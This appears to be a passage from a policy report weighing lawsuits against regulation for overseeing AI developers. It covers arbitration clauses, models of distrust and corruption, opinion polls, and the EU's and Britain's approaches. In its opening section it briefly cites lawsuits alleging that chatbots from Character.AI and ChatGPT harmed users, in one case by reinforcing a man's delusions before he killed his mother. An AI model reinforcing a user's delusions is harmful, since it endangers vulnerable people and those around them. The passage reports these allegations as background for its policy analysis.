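Companies can also keep disputes out of public view. Character.AI and Google did not disclose the terms of their settlement with Garcia and the other families, so later victims can't use them to judge what their own claims are worth. A class settlement such as Anthropic's is public because a judge has to approve it.

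Many consumer contracts send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing without a jury, and forbid class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a 5–4 Supreme Court majority stopped California from striking down bans on class actions in arbitration clauses. In September 2025, a mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration and argued that its liability was limited to $100. The company denied ever claiming such a limit.

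Arbitration clauses generally can't bind people who never agreed to them. Suzanne Adams's son killed her in 2025, and her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. She had never agreed to his contract with OpenAI. A hospital attacked by somebody else's AI agent would be in the same position. Private lawsuits may therefore be more dependable for bystanders than for a company's own customers, provided the bystanders can trace the harm.

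### Are many courts still harder to bend than one agency?

In an earlier example, a friendly government could stop a single agency half the time, but had only about a one in a thousand chance of stopping ten independent lawsuits. But Congress could end all ten suits at once, so they are not fully independent. If there were a 10% chance of a law granting developers immunity, the chance of all ten suits failing would rise to about 10%. That is about a hundred times the chance with fully independent suits, but a fifth of the risk with a single agency.

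A law protecting AI developers from lawsuits would be a poor way to favour one company, because members of Congress would have to vote for it publicly and it would normally protect developers the president dislikes as well as those he supports. Private lawsuits therefore have the greatest advantage over regulation when a government favours a particular developer, and the least when the whole industry lobbies for protection.

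Relying on a few lawyers weakens the advantage somewhat. The two legal groups behind the seven suits of November 2025 had also represented Garcia. If a handful of firms handle most cases, their choices shape which dangers courts hear about, much as an agency's priorities would. But a president can't dismiss these firms, and another firm can take a case they turn down.

This protection covers serious injuries that people can trace to a company able to pay. Legislators could extend it to smaller harms by making losing developers pay plaintiffs' legal fees, setting minimum damages and limiting arbitration clauses. They would have more trouble extending it to risks that have not yet hurt anyone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people need a concrete injury to seek damages in federal court, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. The majority added that letting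 uninjured people enforce the law would intrude on the president's power to do so.

When a company skips a safety test, federal law therefore leaves enforcement largely to officials whom the president can dismiss. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on who can sue, so a state could let its residents sue over a skipped test before anyone is hurt.

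## Public distrust and the choice of oversight in different countries

The United States combines civil juries, large damages and lawyers paid from the award. Few other countries do, so people elsewhere who distrust their officials may not have strong courts to turn to. Countries where people trust one another and their civil servants less also tend to regulate business more.

### Private harm and state abuse

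*The New Comparative Economics* offers a way to think about why. Djankov and colleagues weigh two dangers, which they call disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is the harm that private parties do to one another, for example through theft, careless accidents or bribing a judge. Dictatorship is the harm that the state does, such as seizing property or writing rules that protect a favoured company from competition. Corruption can be either. A company that bribes an inspector to overlook a real hazard adds to disorder, while an official who invents a rule in order to sell exemptions from it adds to dictatorship.

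The framework has four main ways to control business, and each gives the state more power than the one before. Applied to AI, they would be:

- **Private order.** Customers avoid developers with bad safety records, and no official is involved.
- **Courts.** Injured people sue.
- **Regulation.** An agency sets rules, inspects developers and punishes violations.
- **State ownership.** The government builds and runs the models itself.

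Countries can also combine regulation and liability. For example, a legislature can write a specific safety rule and leave it to injured people to enforce in court. Djankov and colleagues think this makes judges harder to sway.

More state power usually means less disorder but more dictatorship, and the best choice has the smallest total loss from the two. The numbers below are invented. Each cell shows the loss from disorder, then the loss from dictatorship.

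| | Private order | Courts | Regulation | State ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A:** restrained officials | 100 + 0 = 100 | 60 + 10 = 70 | **30 + 20 = 50** | 20 + 60 = 80 |
| **Country B:** abusive officials | 100 + 0 = 100 | **60 + 15 = 75** | 30 + 60 = 90 | 20 + 150 = 170 |
| **Country C:** abusive officials, and companies that can bend the courts | 160 + 0 = 160 | 140 + 15 = 155 | **70 + 60 = 130** | 50 + 150 = 200 |

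Country B should rely on courts because its regulators do too much damage. Country C's officials are just as abusive, but it should still regulate because its courts barely restrain companies. The choice between regulation and liability therefore depends on both how abusive a government's officials are and how much harm companies would do without a regulator.

Medieval France and England illustrate the difference. In the 12th and 13th centuries, England was fairly peaceful and could let juries decide the facts of a case. In France, lords could force local courts to rule as they wished, so the crown employed the judges itself, even though a king could abuse his control over them.

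Glaeser and Shleifer's 2001 model left out abuse by officials and produced a different ranking of countries, in which the most honest governments rely on liability. Djankov and colleagues' framework only organises the question, and nobody has measured the losses for AI. The framework also counts a dollar lost to state abuse the same as a dollar lost to a careless company, and people who fear tyranny more than accidents may disagree with that weighting.

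### What the data on distrust show

Aghion, Algan and colleagues, in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), compared distrust and regulation in up to 57 countries. They measured distrust with the World Values Survey, which asked people between 1981 and 2003 whether most people can be trusted or whether "you need to be very careful". It also asked how much confidence they had in civil servants and in major companies. They measured regulation by the number of steps needed to open a business legally in 1999 and by an index of how rigid each country's employment laws were.

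Distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps needed to open a business. Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while many Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries had low trust and many steps. The pattern was similar for distrust of officials. Estimates adjusted for income, education and population imply that opening a business takes about 19% more steps if an extra 10% of a country's people have no confidence in civil servants.

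Distrust of other people had a weaker link with employment law, accounting for only 11% of the variation. Finland, Norway and Sweden combined high trust with rigid rules.

Aghion and colleagues also found that less trusting countries have more formal court procedures. Such procedures make suing slower and more expensive, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on lawsuits because officials are untrustworthy.

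### Why people might want corrupt regulators

The economists explain the pattern with a model in which people choose whether to be "civic". Anyone can start a business, which earns between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Civic owners harm nobody, but uncivic owners impose harm of more than 1 on everyone else, for instance by polluting.

Voters in the model can leave business unregulated or require owners to get an official's permission to open. The officials come from the same population as everyone else and can't tell which owners are civic. Civic officials refuse everyone because they fear the harm uncivic owners could do. Uncivic officials sell permission for 0.5, the price that earns them the most. Civic owners won't pay a bribe, so the only businesses that open belong to uncivic owners who would earn more than 0.5 and who meet an uncivic official.

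If each uncivic business does 2 of harm, the average result per person is:

| Share of people who are civic | No regulation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

In the last row, every official takes bribes, yet regulation cuts the loss by more than half. Half of the harmful businesses can't afford the bribe, so they never open. Even if voters knew how corrupt the officials were, they would want regulation whenever fewer than about 73% of people are civic.

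People's expectations then keep each society where it is. In a country with regulation and bribery, uncivic people do better, because only they can collect bribes or pay them to get permission. In a country without regulation, civic people do slightly better. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone is civic and there is no regulation, and one in which everyone is uncivic and regulation is heavy and corrupt.

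The model shows that regulation by corrupt officials can be better than none. It doesn't show this for partisan officials, and the argument works much less well for them. The bribe is useful because it keeps out the businesses that earn least, and any uncivic owner can pay it. An AI regulator that sold approval to every developer at the same price would at least discourage some releases. A regulator that favoured the president's friends over opponents would approve a friend's dangerous AI model and block an opponent's safe one.

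### Do distrustful people really want more regulation?

Survey answers from tens of thousands of people partly support the model. Respondents who distrusted other people or major companies were more likely to say that government should take more responsibility for providing for people. Distrust of civil servants made no clear difference to that answer. Respondents who distrusted civil servants were slightly more likely to think competition is harmful, but someone can think that without wanting officials to have more power.

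A 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries gives more direct evidence. People who distrusted their government were about 3 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy might sometimes be better than a market one. For distrust of foreign companies, the difference was more than twice as large. These results suggest that distrust of officials does little to reduce demand for state control, and that distrust of business increases it.

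This evidence does not prove that distrust causes regulation. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good way to isolate cause and effect, because factors that shape trust, such as colonial history, may also shape a country's laws directly. The link also disappears among poor countries. The data cover business permits and employment rules, and the findings may not carry over to safety tests for a handful of AI developers.

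The end of communism provides some evidence that regulation also affects distrust. Governments that had controlled nearly everything suddenly allowed private business in countries where people didn't trust one another. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more there than in the established market economies, and people became more hostile to competition. The model predicts this, but the deep recessions and political upheaval in these countries may also have caused it.

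Even a proven link would only explain why distrustful countries regulate heavily, not show that they are right to. In the model, people are better off in the unregulated civic society, but a country of uncivic people can't become one just by repealing its rules.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pollsters have more recently asked about AI directly. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 in the United States, conducted in early 2025. Pew asked how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". In the median country, 55% had a lot of trust or some trust in their own country.

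| Country | Trust their own country | Trust the EU |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% |
| France | 47% | 47% |
| United States | 44% | 43% |
| Italy | 37% | 42% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% |

The United States scores even lower in figures published by Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. In that survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share of any country, compared with 81% in Singapore. The two surveys used different questions and covered different countries, so the figures don't contradict each other.

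A word like "effectively" combines government capacity and political trustworthiness, which this report separates. Someone who answers "not too much" may think officials are ignorant, biased, or wrong about how strict the rules should be. The answers also depend on who is in power. Poushter and colleagues found that in most countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country with AI.

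Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI has shifted with the president's party. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. After a Republican replaced a Democrat as president, that share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The interviews ended the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, so their dispute can't explain the change.

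These numbers are therefore a poor guide to whether an agency is impartial. A country that moved power from agencies to courts whenever trust fell would please one party's voters, then have to reverse the change after the next election.

Most Americans still want more regulation. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation.

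If 67% of Americans lack confidence in the government and 74% think it does too little, at least 41% hold both views (67 + 74 − 100). That looks like the pattern Aghion and colleagues describe, but their explanation, that people think government is bad and business is worse, doesn't fit so well, because Pew found that fewer Americans lacked confidence in AI companies (59%) than in the government. Some may lack confidence in the government because they expect it to do too little. None of these questions offered lawsuits as an alternative, so the answers don't show whether people would prefer courts to regulators.

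### The European Union's regulator and its new rights to sue

The EU is strengthening both regulation and liability. The European Commission already enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and the revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. The directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A judge can order a developer to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The same presumption applies if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. This is close to the combination Djankov and colleagues describe, in which the state writes the rule and private people enforce it. But it is unclear whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such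 safety rules. In most cases, developers also have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, and the makers of frontier models will probably use it often.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for death, injury, and damage to personal property or data. If criminals used a defective model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient hurt by the shutdown might have a claim against the developer under the directive, but the hospital would have to prove under national law that the developer was at fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier for both organisations and individuals. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

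The EU relies on the Commission to be able to judge frontier models and to treat their developers alike. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and no national leader can dismiss them. Developers can also challenge fines in the EU courts. But the Commission also negotiates trade deals and promotes European industry, so it might be lenient with an American developer to avoid a tariff, or harsh with one to help a European rival.

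The arrangement also depends on courts in 27 countries being able to handle technical cases. Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and if a government misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The new rules don't cover products put on the market before the rules apply.

Dividing oversight of AI between EU officials and national judges is a sensible response to distrust. Greeks are much more likely to trust the EU with AI than to trust their own country with it, and the EU gives them a regulator that the Greek government doesn't control. If the Commission protected a favoured developer, an injured Greek could still sue in a Greek court. A government that wanted to shield the developer completely would have to influence both the Commission and the courts.

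### Britain's testers without powers

As of early December 2026, Britain has no AI statute that gives its testing institute binding powers. Regulators in areas such as medicines and data protection can act within their own fields. People harmed by AI can sue for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. But it is unsettled whether software on its own counts as a product under the Act, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

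This arrangement relies on developers to cooperate and on courts to deal with those that cause harm. Shleifer has doubts about the cost, predictability and impartiality of courts, but British courts should do well on impartiality. An independent commission selects judges in England and Wales, so they have no voters to please by ruling against companies from elsewhere, and juries rarely sit in civil cases. Cost is a bigger problem. The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, and although personal injury claimants have some protection from this, a hospital suing a frontier developer would risk a very large bill.

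The institute's limited powers also mean that a partisan minister can't use it to ban a rival's model. That would suit a country that distrusts its officials, but 57% of Britons trusted theirs to regulate AI, slightly above the median in Pew's survey. Distrust probably doesn't explain the British choice, which ministers have often presented as a way to attract AI companies. Djankov and colleagues' reasoning implies that a country with fairly trusted officials and expensive courts could safely give its testers more power, starting with a legal right to examine every frontier model.

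Djankov and colleagues warn that institutions that work well in one country can fail in another, as many colonies found with the laws of European empires. This is a risk for countries tempted to copy the EU's AI Act. A single country would have to give the Commission's powers to a national agency, which its own president or prime minister might control.
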